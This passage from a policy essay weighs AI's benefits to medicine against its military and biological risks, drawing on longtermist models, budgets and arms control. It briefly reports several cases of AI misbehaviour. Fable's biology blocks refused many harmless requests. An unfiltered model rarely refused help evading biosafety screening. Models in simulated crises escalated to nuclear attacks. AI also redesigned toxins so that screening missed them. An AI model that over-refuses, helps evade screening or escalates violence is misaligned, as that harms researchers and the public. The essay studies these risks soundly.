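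In June, Anthropic said that judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold for novel weapons in August, so judgements from before and after that date may not be strictly comparable.

Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the widely read AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on research problems. No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is below CB-2 but doubts that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

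OpenAI has two similar levels, High and Critical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biology and chemistry. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, found Astra highly capable but with no distinct jump over earlier models.

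These thresholds conflict with the hopes for medicine. According to Anthropic's testers, Mythos 5.2 overestimates how new its ideas are and misjudges which technical details matter. Those faults help keep it below CB-2, but also make it bad at inventing treatments. Amodei's "virtual biologist" would have to overcome them. An AI that could stand in for the best biologists would almost certainly cross CB-2, so if his medical forecast comes true, the most serious biological risk will probably arrive about the same time.

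### Medicines that came from military research

Knowledge has also passed from military research to medicine. In 1942 the pharmacologists Louis Goodman and Alfred Gilman were studying mustard gas for the US government. They arranged for a patient with lymphoma to receive a related compound, nitrogen mustard, and his tumours shrank temporarily. Nitrogen mustard became the first modern chemotherapy drug.

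Armed forces have also paid for medicine because they needed it. Penicillin was little used outside laboratories until the Second World War, when the US government organised companies to mass-produce it for wounded soldiers. American output rose about 80-fold between 1943 and 1944. In 2013 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop mRNA drugs, seven years before the company's Covid-19 vaccine.

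These cases count in favour of military research, but they don't show that it is a good way to advance medicine, because health agencies might have done more with the same money. Penicillin is the best case for the military, since Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928 and nobody mass-produced it in the more than ten years of peace that followed.

### What access rules can separate

Developers now try to separate good uses from bad ones by controlling who can ask a model for what. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

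The rules hinder honest researchers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August the company cut the earlier Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It kept the blocks on virology, which vaccine developers need, and on toxicology, which anyone checking a drug's safety needs. Large companies can presumably get through the vetting for Mythos more easily than a small laboratory in a poor country.

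Safeguards can also fail. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer layer of filters off and found that the model rarely refused requests for help evading biological safety screening. OpenAI corrected this before release, and every version with full safeguards refused all such requests.

Specialised models separate medicine from most military uses but do little to separate it from biological weapons. A model that specialises in biology is unlikely to plan an air campaign, but it may know more about dangerous biology than a general model does. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on its model for the life sciences, covers the model's skill in medicinal chemistry and genomics alongside tests for biological risk and rules on who may use it.

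How far people can separate the uses therefore depends on what AI is providing.

| What AI provides | Examples | Can people keep the uses apart? |
|---|---|---|
| A finished service | Reading scans, steering a drone | Mostly, by choosing what to build and buy |
| Expert help in a risky field | Virology, toxicology, finding software flaws | Partly, by vetting users, at a cost to honest ones |
| A general model's abilities | Reasoning, coding, planning | Only by limiting who may use them and for what |
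| A discovery | A new superconductor, a weakness in a code | Hardly at all once others know it |

Ranking medicine, science and war by their effects is most useful for finished services. A health ministry can pay for AI that diagnoses tuberculosis without helping any army, so it makes sense to ask whether another use would do more good. The ranking is least useful for discoveries and general abilities, because anyone who speeds up science as a whole gets its medical and military results together. They can still estimate which results will be larger, but they can't choose one without the other.

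The order in which results arrive may then matter as much as their size. A code-breaking method can work the day someone finds it, while a new drug still needs years of trials. So even if faster science eventually helps medicine far more than war, some of its dangers could come years before most of its cures.

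## Does earlier progress change the long run or only bring it forward?

If AI brings a cancer cure ten years early, it will save millions of people who would have died waiting. But someone born in the year 3000 may be no better off, because doctors would have had the cure for centuries either way. If AI instead helps to start a war that ends humanity, nobody will be born in the year 3000.

Philosophers who study the long run would call the early cure an advancement, because the world reaches the same future sooner. They would call the war a trajectory change, because it permanently alters which future the world reaches. Whether medicine or war ranks first could depend on how much an advancement is worth compared with a trajectory change.

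### Why Bostrom put safety before speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with an argument for faster technological progress. He supposes people could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If each of its roughly 10^13 stars supported 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at a time. Each century of delay would then mean about 10^23 fewer lives, or more than ten trillion fewer for every second. Speeding up technology by even one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

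Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would prevent only a tiny share of the happy lives that are possible, while extinction would prevent all of them. For someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least 10 million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.

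Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, made the argument more general, arguing that what matters most is the path along which our descendants develop over millions of years. He separates changing that path from moving along it faster. Extinction is only one way to change it. The framers of the US Constitution, for example, could easily have written something different, and their choices still shape American politics because the document is hard to amend. Most medical discoveries don't change the path in this way, since somebody else would have made them a few years later.

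### Ord's curve of value

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws history as a curve. Its height, v(t), is how much value the world contains at time t, which could mean total happiness minus suffering. If humanity ends τ years from now, the value of the whole future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

Here v̄ is the average height of the curve. Bringing all progress forward by δ years shifts the curve left, and the result depends on what happens at its far end.

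- If the end has a fixed date, for example because the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, the world skips δ years at today's level and gets δ extra years at the final level. The gain is about (v_τ − v₀) × δ, where v₀ is today's level and v_τ the final one.
- If progress itself causes the end, for example through a weapon that destroys humanity soon after its invention, the end also comes δ years sooner. The world skips δ years at today's level and gets nothing in return, so it loses about v₀ × δ.

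Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), also by Ord, compares progress that also brings forward humanity's end to skipping an early song on an album where every song is better than the last. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. Historians can show that past progress made life better, but that evidence has no bearing on whether progress will also bring forward humanity's end.

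Neither formula includes the length of the future. If the final level is the same, a ten-year advance is worth the same to a civilisation that lasts a million years as to one that lasts a billion. Preventing extinction, by contrast, is worth a thousand times more in the longer case.

A permanent increase in the speed of progress would differ from a single advance, because the lead would keep growing. But Ord doubts that many people could take credit for such an increase. Farming, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first mostly brought it forward. And if life eventually stops getting better, reaching that point sooner adds little to a very long future.

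### A ten-year advance and a small cut in extinction risk

Suppose the world now produces 1 unit of value a year, will soon produce 10, and will stay at 10 until humanity ends in a million years. The whole future is then worth about 10 million units.

| Change | Effect in units | Share of the whole future |
|---|---|---|
| All progress comes ten years sooner, fixed end | +90 | About 1 part in 100,000 |
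| All progress comes ten years sooner, and so does the end | −10 | 1 part in 1,000,000, lost |
| The chance of extinction falls by 0.1 percentage points | +10,000 | 1 part in 1,000 |

The cut in extinction risk is worth about 100 times as much as the better of the two advances. Amodei's fastest case for biology, 100 years of progress in ten, would be an advance of 90 years. Even if it applied to everything people value, it would be worth 810 units, less than a tenth of the value of the cut in risk.

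The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- Value adds up over time, and a year counts the same whenever it comes.
- Humanity will last a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, if it survives the present danger.
- Future life will be good, and much better than life today. If it stayed at today's level, an advance would add nothing.
- All progress moves forward by ten years and stays ahead. An advance in medicine alone would be worth less.
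- Extinction would come soon and destroy nearly all future value.
- Humanity would otherwise almost certainly survive the present danger. If its chance were only 80 per cent, the same cut in risk would be worth 1 part in 800.

The comparison also leaves out how much effort each option would take. Ord thinks that bringing all progress forward by a year might take a year's effort from everyone alive, and that cutting extinction risk by one in a million looks much easier. That is plausible, but nobody can measure a cut of that size.

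The assumption that humanity will last a million years affects this comparison most. Suppose that after the present danger humanity faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year. It would last 1,000 years on average, and the future would be worth about 10,000 units. The ten-year advance would add about 90 units, but the cut in risk would add only 10. The two would add the same amount if humanity could expect to last about 9,000 years. So the argument for putting the prevention of extinction first is strongest for people who think that today's dangers are unusual and that humanity will be much safer once it has survived them.

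### Discounting and tiny probabilities

Economists usually give less weight to later benefits, which has much the same effect as shortening the future. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, an endless future with the same benefits every year is worth only 100 times one year's benefits. Any rate above roughly 0.01 per cent would make the ten-year advance worth more than the cut in extinction risk, and governments routinely use rates a hundred times higher.

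Ord accepts most reasons for discounting money, such as that it earns interest and that people in the future will probably be richer and need it less. But those reasons don't apply to his curve, which measures value itself. That leaves only the view that people matter less because they live later. At 1 per cent a year, one death today would count as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which few people would defend. It is more reasonable to discount for the chance that humanity will already have ended, or that the effects of a decision will have faded. That could still favour medicine, since the effects of a cure in the 2030s are much easier to foresee.

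A related worry is that tiny probabilities can become decisive when the future population is enormous. If the world holds 10 billion people for a million years and each lives for 80, there will be 125 trillion lives. A project that cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth 125,000 lives, although nobody could tell whether it had worked. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, by the economist Matt Clancy (2023), gives a more extreme case, in which a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity will settle the galaxy, with a billion times today's population for billions of years, is worth more than a million years of the present world. People who find this reasoning absurd can still worry about AI and war, because many experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or more. But they have good reason to distrust a ranking that depends on a speculative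 future and a change in risk that can't be measured.

### Giving priority to people alive now

On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it harms people who exist or will exist anyway, and the absence of later generations does not make it worse. Bostrom considered this view in 2003. Each person then alive would lose about 40 years of life, a disaster he thought comparable with world poverty, hunger and disease. Speed also matters much more on this view, because a cure that arrives after a patient's death does not help that patient.

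Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much risk people alive today should accept for much longer lives. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, they could expect another 1,400 years. With a chance x that it kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

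(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent, but that limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent. If people discounted later years of their own lives at 3 per cent, the limit for the 1,400-year case would fall to about 44 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure also comes from comparing launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, some delay is often best, typically a few years unless the risk is very high and falls slowly. He favours building the technology quickly and then pausing before using it fully, since researchers could learn most from studying the real system. The best launch date differs from person to person, because the old and the sick have less time to wait than the young.

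In a reply to readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a better view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent. The paper's calculation does leave out all people born later, who were the main concern of Bostrom's 2003 paper.

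### Jones on longer lives and AI risk

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks a similar question about income. In his basic model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year that people use it. He chose the second number only for illustration. People should keep using the AI until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = g / δ

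where g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk, so that the right-hand side is 10. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times their average consumption of $40,000. The ratio rises as they get richer, because extra goods matter less and less while another year in which to enjoy them matters more. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

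| γ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, g / δ would be 5, which is already below 6, so people should stop at once whatever the value of γ.

Longer lives change the result because a lower death rate, unlike more consumption, does not quickly lose its value to people who already have plenty. Jones's explanation is that lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. A patient may care little whether cancer or AI kills them and want only the lowest total risk. In the model, even people with a γ of 3 would accept an extinction risk of about 25 per cent if AI halved death rates. This is the strongest economic argument for ranking medicine above wealth as a reason to build advanced AI.

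*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to include growth without AI and safety research during a pause. Corrected code from August 2025 shows that some pause is best under certain assumptions. If ordinary medicine would eventually lengthen lives anyway, AI's benefit is only that it does so sooner, which is a weaker argument for haste.

### Clancy on science and engineered pandemics

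Clancy asks whether faster science is good if it also helps people make deadlier viruses. He expects a "time of perils", which begins when small groups can design such viruses. Pausing science for a year would delay that danger by a year but also delay the benefits.

Clancy first simplifies the problem to a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. An extra year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125 per cent through higher income and 0.261 per cent through better health, or 0.386 per cent in total. It also exposes the child to one more dangerous year, and if the child dies, the grandchild is never born. Because each death means the loss of two lives, science is worth having only if the yearly risk of death is less than half the total gain, or about 0.19 per cent. In Clancy's fuller models, the limit is 0.13 to 0.15 per cent.

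Clancy takes his estimates of the actual danger from a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated such risks. The superforecasters' answers imply an added yearly risk of death of about 0.002 per cent, and the experts' answers about 0.04 per cent, both well below the limit. Setting extinction aside, he estimates that a dollar spent on science does 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

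The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. The table shows how valuable the distant future would have to be, in years of the whole world's present welfare, for faster science to do more harm than good.

| Forecasters | Yearly risk of extinction | Faster science does net harm if the distant future is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 19,000 to 91,000 years |
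| Subject experts | 0.023% | 95 to 472 years |

The million-year future in the worked example exceeds every number in the last column. Anyone who accepts that example should therefore oppose faster science on either forecast, unless Clancy's model is missing something. He suggests that the dangerous discoveries may already be public, in which case a pause would delay only the benefits, or that faster science may end the dangerous period sooner.

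Clancy puts the chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction at about 6 per cent. He multiplies a one-in-four chance that the experts are right by a one-in-two chance that a pause would still help and a one-in-two chance that science cannot end the danger. He trusts the superforecasters more than the experts, partly because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also gave lower risks. But he reaches 6 per cent by treating the superforecasters' risk as too small to matter, which is false if the future is worth a million years. He also accepts that a very large loss in a few cases could outweigh the gains in the rest. He declines to multiply that loss by its probability because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and all the forecasts predate today's AI.

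### How medicine could change the path

Ord accepts that some kinds of progress do more than bring the future forward. He mentions defensive technologies, collective wisdom and moral progress. Medicine could also change the long run in several ways, not all of them good.

Better vaccines and treatments could end the time of perils sooner. Clancy notes that medical research responds strongly to a crisis, as when the US government greatly increased funding for infectious disease research after AIDS appeared. If faster medicine shortened the dangerous period by ten years, the chance of extinction would fall by about 0.23 percentage points at the experts' yearly risk, more than twice the cut in the worked example. At the superforecasters' risk it would fall by 0.0016 points, a cut worth little more than the ten-year advance. So whether medicine can compete with preventing war over the very long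 run may depend on its use against engineered pandemics and on which forecasters are right. Protection from natural diseases would add much less, because they are very unlikely to kill everyone.

Treatments that slow ageing could also make people more patient about AI. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that medicine, without superintelligence, will cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. A specialised medical AI that could achieve this would weaken the best person-affecting argument for building superintelligence quickly.

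The same treatments could keep dictators alive for centuries. This would be most dangerous if they also had loyal AI police and soldiers, because slower ageing alone would not protect them from coups or revolts.

Longer lives might change values too. Societies may change their moral views partly because older generations die, so slower ageing could preserve today's prejudices. It could also make people care more about the year 2300, since they might expect to see it. Neither effect would matter much in the very long run if later generations could change their minds. But if humanity's values became fixed at some point, a change that made every later year 0.1 per cent better would be worth as much as the cut in extinction risk in the worked example.

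## What should governments and funders put first?

The use of AI that will matter most may not be the one where extra money or effort does the most good. Medicine could be the most beneficial use of AI and still gain little from one more grant, because companies and governments already spend so much on it.

### Where the next dollar does most

People who advise donors usually estimate the value of an extra dollar by multiplying three factors:

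- Scale is how much good it would do to solve 1 per cent of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1 per cent increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar would increase the resources. It is higher for problems that receive little money.

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder has an extra $10 million and can give it to either of two domains.

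| | Large domain | Small domain |
|---|---|---|
| Value of solving 1 per cent of the problem | 10 units | 1 unit |
| Share solved by 1 per cent more resources | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Current yearly spending | $100 billion | $200 million |
| Increase from an extra $10 million | 0.01% | 5% |
| Good done by the extra $10 million | 0.01 units | 0.25 units |

An extra dollar does 25 times as much good in the small domain as in the large one, even though the small domain matters a tenth as much and is half as tractable. This advantage shrinks as the small domain's budget grows and, if tractability stays the same, disappears once that budget reaches $5 billion a year. The large domain would still have 20 times as much money, so someone can consistently believe that medicine deserves most of the budget and that the next dollar should go elsewhere.

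The method can mislead, because low spending may mean that earlier funders found nothing useful to buy. It also suits grants better than laws, since changing the rules on drug trials takes little money but a lot of political attention.

80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* uses similar reasoning to put AI's dangers first. It estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important ones, far fewer than work on climate change. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that technical research on AI misuse and loss of control receives roughly $100 million a year, though this may leave out much of what AI companies spend on their own models. By comparison, one drug-design company, Isomorphic Labs, raised 50 times that amount in November 2026.

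### If medicine and science matter most

Private money reaches some parts of medicine much better than others, because markets undersupply work whose benefits nobody can sell, such as testing a treatment that no company can patent or repeating published experiments to check the results. The Launch Sequence, a collection of projects that IFP wants people to build, is meant partly to fill these gaps.

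IFP cites global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's list of medical technologies that look achievable but will probably not arrive within five years. They include malaria vaccines and tuberculosis vaccines for adults, and together they would save around 3.6 million lives a year. Most of the people who need them are too poor to attract much private investment, so public money could make more difference here than it would if spent on another cancer drug.

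IFP also wants to open up scientific data that sit unused on government and university computers. It complains that scientists who lead research projects spend almost half their time on grant paperwork and can wait 20 months for the money, and it blames the FDA for stalling new drugs for years. The criticism of the FDA is partly misdirected, because human trials take far longer than the agency's review. A government that puts medicine first should therefore begin with the rules and costs of trials.

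One neglected way to shorten trials is to establish more surrogate endpoints (early measures of benefit), such as bone density in osteoporosis. No single company has much reason to pay for this, because its competitors would benefit equally.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the main American programme for applying AI to science, in November 2025. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 agencies and a goal of doubling the country's R&D output. In one project, the health department will provide data on childhood cancers, and the Department of Energy will use its supercomputers to train models on hundreds of rare subtypes. Skinner (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation will spend $400 million over four years on 20 laboratories that AI can program remotely. The Department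 of Energy (2026) reports that outside partners have pledged more than $800 million in computing, expertise, access to models and direct funding.

Such laboratories should help with the shortage of data that slows biology, but they do little about trials. Only one of the four health projects in the announcement is meant to get new treatments to patients faster, by combining scattered medical data.

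The Genesis Mission also includes military work. One project would speed up the design, testing and certification of components for conventional and nuclear weapons. Skinner reports that the Pentagon expects to contribute over $1.3 billion in the 2027 fiscal year. Taxpayers who support the programme because it could help children with cancer are therefore also paying for some weapons research.

Budget cuts could cancel part of the benefit, because an AI programme adds less to science if the laboratories that join it lose their ordinary grants. The Daily Herald's *Trump requests record-breaking budget of $1.5 trillion for Pentagon* reports that the president's 2027 proposal would cut about $73 billion from spending outside defence, including health research. Deborah Ross, a Democratic congresswoman, had already warned that earlier cuts to the Department of Energy would weaken the Genesis Mission,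 according to AIP.

People who agree with Erdil and Barnett that AI's use in ordinary work matters most would instead spend the money on helping hospitals, factories and small businesses adopt it, and on supporting workers who lose their jobs as a result. Large companies will pay for their own adoption, so public money would probably make more difference to small organisations and displaced workers.

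### If military outcomes matter most

Someone who puts military outcomes first will most want to prevent nuclear war and any irreversible seizure of power. The easiest precaution is to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands, a principle Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in November 2024. A country gives up little by doing this, since nuclear weapons have deterred attacks for decades without AI making the decision.

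But a human decision can still depend on information from AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a Pentagon plan to link sensors and commanders across all the armed services, including nuclear command, in a network where AI sorts the information. A president could then make the final decision personally and still start a war because an AI summary was wrong.

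Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them sometimes chose violent or nuclear attacks. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. The models in both studies are now old, and no one in a simulation is held back by the thought of real victims, but governments could cheaply repeat such tests on any model they plan to use.

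Limits on the weapons themselves are harder to enforce. A 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, point out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers cannot yet inspect a model's internal workings and prove to a rival's experts that it will behave safely. Even if they could, a drone that waited for human approval during an inspection could later receive software that let it attack without approval.

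Research on verification is therefore a good candidate for more funding, since nearly every ambitious proposal for military AI arms control depends on verification. Fujimoto and Benz list other obstacles to arms control: private companies lead AI development, the technology needs far less specialised infrastructure than nuclear weapons, and it can change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating. They think it may be too early for binding limits and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, through which governments tell each other more about their military AI without promising to give anything up.

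Crisis channels are among the most practical of these measures. If an AI system attacked something by mistake, the government responsible would need a quick and trusted way to tell the other side. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. It will help only if officials on both sides answer it and believe what they hear, but that is much easier to arrange than software inspections.

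None of this would stop a leader from using AI to seize power at home. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, training military systems to refuse illegal orders, and preventing any one person from controlling the most capable models. The people these rules would restrain often have to approve them. The rules are probably easier to pass before armies depend on AI.

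### If the uses cannot be separated

If the same models and discoveries serve every domain, governments achieve less by choosing which uses to subsidise. They would have to set rules for general models, such as safety tests before release and checks on who can use the riskiest abilities. They could also control the physical materials an attacker would need.

The best example is screening DNA orders. Someone who designs a dangerous virus with AI still has to make it, and the easiest way is to order DNA from a company. IFP supports a White House plan to require these companies to check orders against known dangerous sequences and verify their customers' identities. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, even one they downloaded and stripped of its safeguards.

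The screening of DNA orders needs constant improvement. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Updated software then caught most of the redesigned versions that seemed likely to work. An attacker could also use a supplier that does no screening, so one country's rules offer limited protection.

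Controls on models mostly just delay access to them, because models that anyone can download have tended to catch up with the best ones within a year. IFP calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", and governments could use it to stockpile protective equipment and monitor sewage for new diseases. IFP sympathises with critics who think it is too brittle to require a licence for every model above some level of computing power. That is a fair criticism of relying on licences alone, but in biology, where IFP thinks attackers have the advantage, even a few months' delay could matter.

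### Building protection first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed a more general answer, called differential technological development. He argued that governments and researchers should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea with more emphasis on the order in which technologies arrive. The protective technologies they describe make a risky activity safer, defend people against its effects, or replace it. For research on dangerous viruses, these could be better containment, a vaccine, and experiments that need no live virus.

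A simple example shows why order matters. Suppose terrorists will be able to make a deadly new virus in 10 years, a good defence will be ready in 15, and there is a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year in between.

| Change | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 15 | 9.6% |
| Both come five years sooner | Year 5 | Year 10 | 9.6% |
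| All research goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 4.9% |
| Only the defence comes three years sooner | Year 10 | Year 12 | 4.0% |

Doubling the speed of all research also cuts the risk, as Clancy suggested it might, and brings cures sooner. But getting the defence three years sooner cuts the risk slightly more and should be much easier. Preventing a catastrophe could also change the distant future, unlike getting a cure sooner.

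Governments have influenced the course of technologies before. IFP cites fission research, which the United States made secret in 1942, and the Human Genome Project, which put gene sequences into the public domain before companies could patent them all. The US government also accelerated Covid-19 vaccines through Operation Warp Speed. But each of these efforts involved a fairly specific technology, and AI is much more general.

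IFP uses the idea but criticises its original version for considering only the risks of new technology. People are already dying of malaria and tuberculosis, and a programme that paid only for protection against future dangers would not help them. If those dangers proved small, the programme would have wasted years. This is a good reason to fund some medicine for its own sake, but a weaker objection to Bostrom's version, which favoured beneficial technologies in general.

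Deciding what counts as protective is harder. Even missile defence might make a country more tempted to strike first, if it could shoot down the few missiles its rival had left after that strike. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 2026 the Trump administration asked for $17.5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*.

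In cybersecurity, the same tool can find flaws and help repair them, so it matters who gets it first. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US government an early warning about weaknesses in widely used cryptography. This should help the government protect its networks, but it also employs people to break other countries' codes.

### What the United States is spending

The United States plans to spend far more on military AI than on AI for science, but much of the military money may never arrive. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, lists $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems in the 2027 budget request and another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the budget of one office, the autonomous warfare group known as DAWG, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about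 240 times as much.

Only $1 billion of DAWG's money is in the ordinary budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The rest depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Oliverio's *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) reports that in October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still asking for about $50 billion this way. A month later the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the full $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

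*Defense, 2027* summarises the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, which is also not law. The bill would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG.

About $46 billion of the request for AI and joint command also depends on budget reconciliation. Without that money, $12.5 billion would remain, two and a half times the $5 billion for the Genesis Mission. This comparison is rough because some of the Genesis money is military and some covers several years. It also leaves out private investment, which is much larger in medicine than in nuclear safety or verification. So we cannot tell from public budgets alone which domain is more neglected.

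### Which rules bind and which do not

The laws of war already apply to armed forces that use AI, so deliberately attacking civilians is illegal even if software selects the target. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and governments disagree about whether one is needed.

Governments came close to starting negotiations on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference of the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. But the convention works by consensus, so a few countries can block negotiations that most others support. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing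 law was enough.

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead that experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss hosts called this a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

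The supporters could write a treaty of their own, as other governments did for landmines in 1997. It would bind only the countries that joined, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. Countries can also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty in 2025 because of the danger from Russia.

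The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding and covers many uses of AI. It requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and those built solely for scientific research. The law can therefore cover software that helps a doctor, but not software that only picks targets for a drone. It also covers a general model that serves both purposes when a company sells it to the public, so it may still affect armies indirectly.

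The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have promised less. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its account, China said that AI should remain "always under human control", which could mean anything from a person approving each strike to a person being able to switch a system off.

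The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, also from November, is written but voluntary. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

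New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note. A new agreement on warheads might reduce the danger from military AI more than any current declaration about AI, because inspectors know how to check warheads and a smaller arsenal would limit the damage from any mistake.

### Choosing when the ranking is uncertain

Funders who are unsure which view is right can start with measures that make sense under several of them. Repairing software and replacing weak encryption protect hospitals, businesses and weapons systems. Vaccines and early detection help against both natural and engineered diseases. Screening DNA orders might even help honest biologists, since AI companies could relax some of their restrictions if dangerous orders were harder to place.

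In the table, "main" means a belief makes the measure a leading priority, and "also" means it gives some support. Bold marks measures that at least three beliefs support. A measure that many beliefs support is not necessarily the best use of the next dollar. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches appears under only one belief, but governments should do it anyway because it costs so little and a failure would be so terrible.

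| Measure | Medicine and science matter most | Ordinary work matters most | Military outcomes matter most | The uses cannot be separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Repairing software and replacing weak encryption** | Also | Also | Main | Main |
| **Vaccines and early detection of new diseases** | Main | | Also | Main |
| **DNA screening** | Also | | Also | Main |
| **Audits of AI systems for secret loyalties** | | Also | Main | Also |
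| Testing and access rules for general models | | | Also | Main |
| Research on verifying military AI | | | Main | Also |
| Human control of nuclear launch, and crisis channels | | | Main | |
| Faster trials and better early measures of benefit | Main | | | |
| Shared scientific data and robotic laboratories | Main | | | |
| Help with adopting AI and support for displaced workers | | Main | | |
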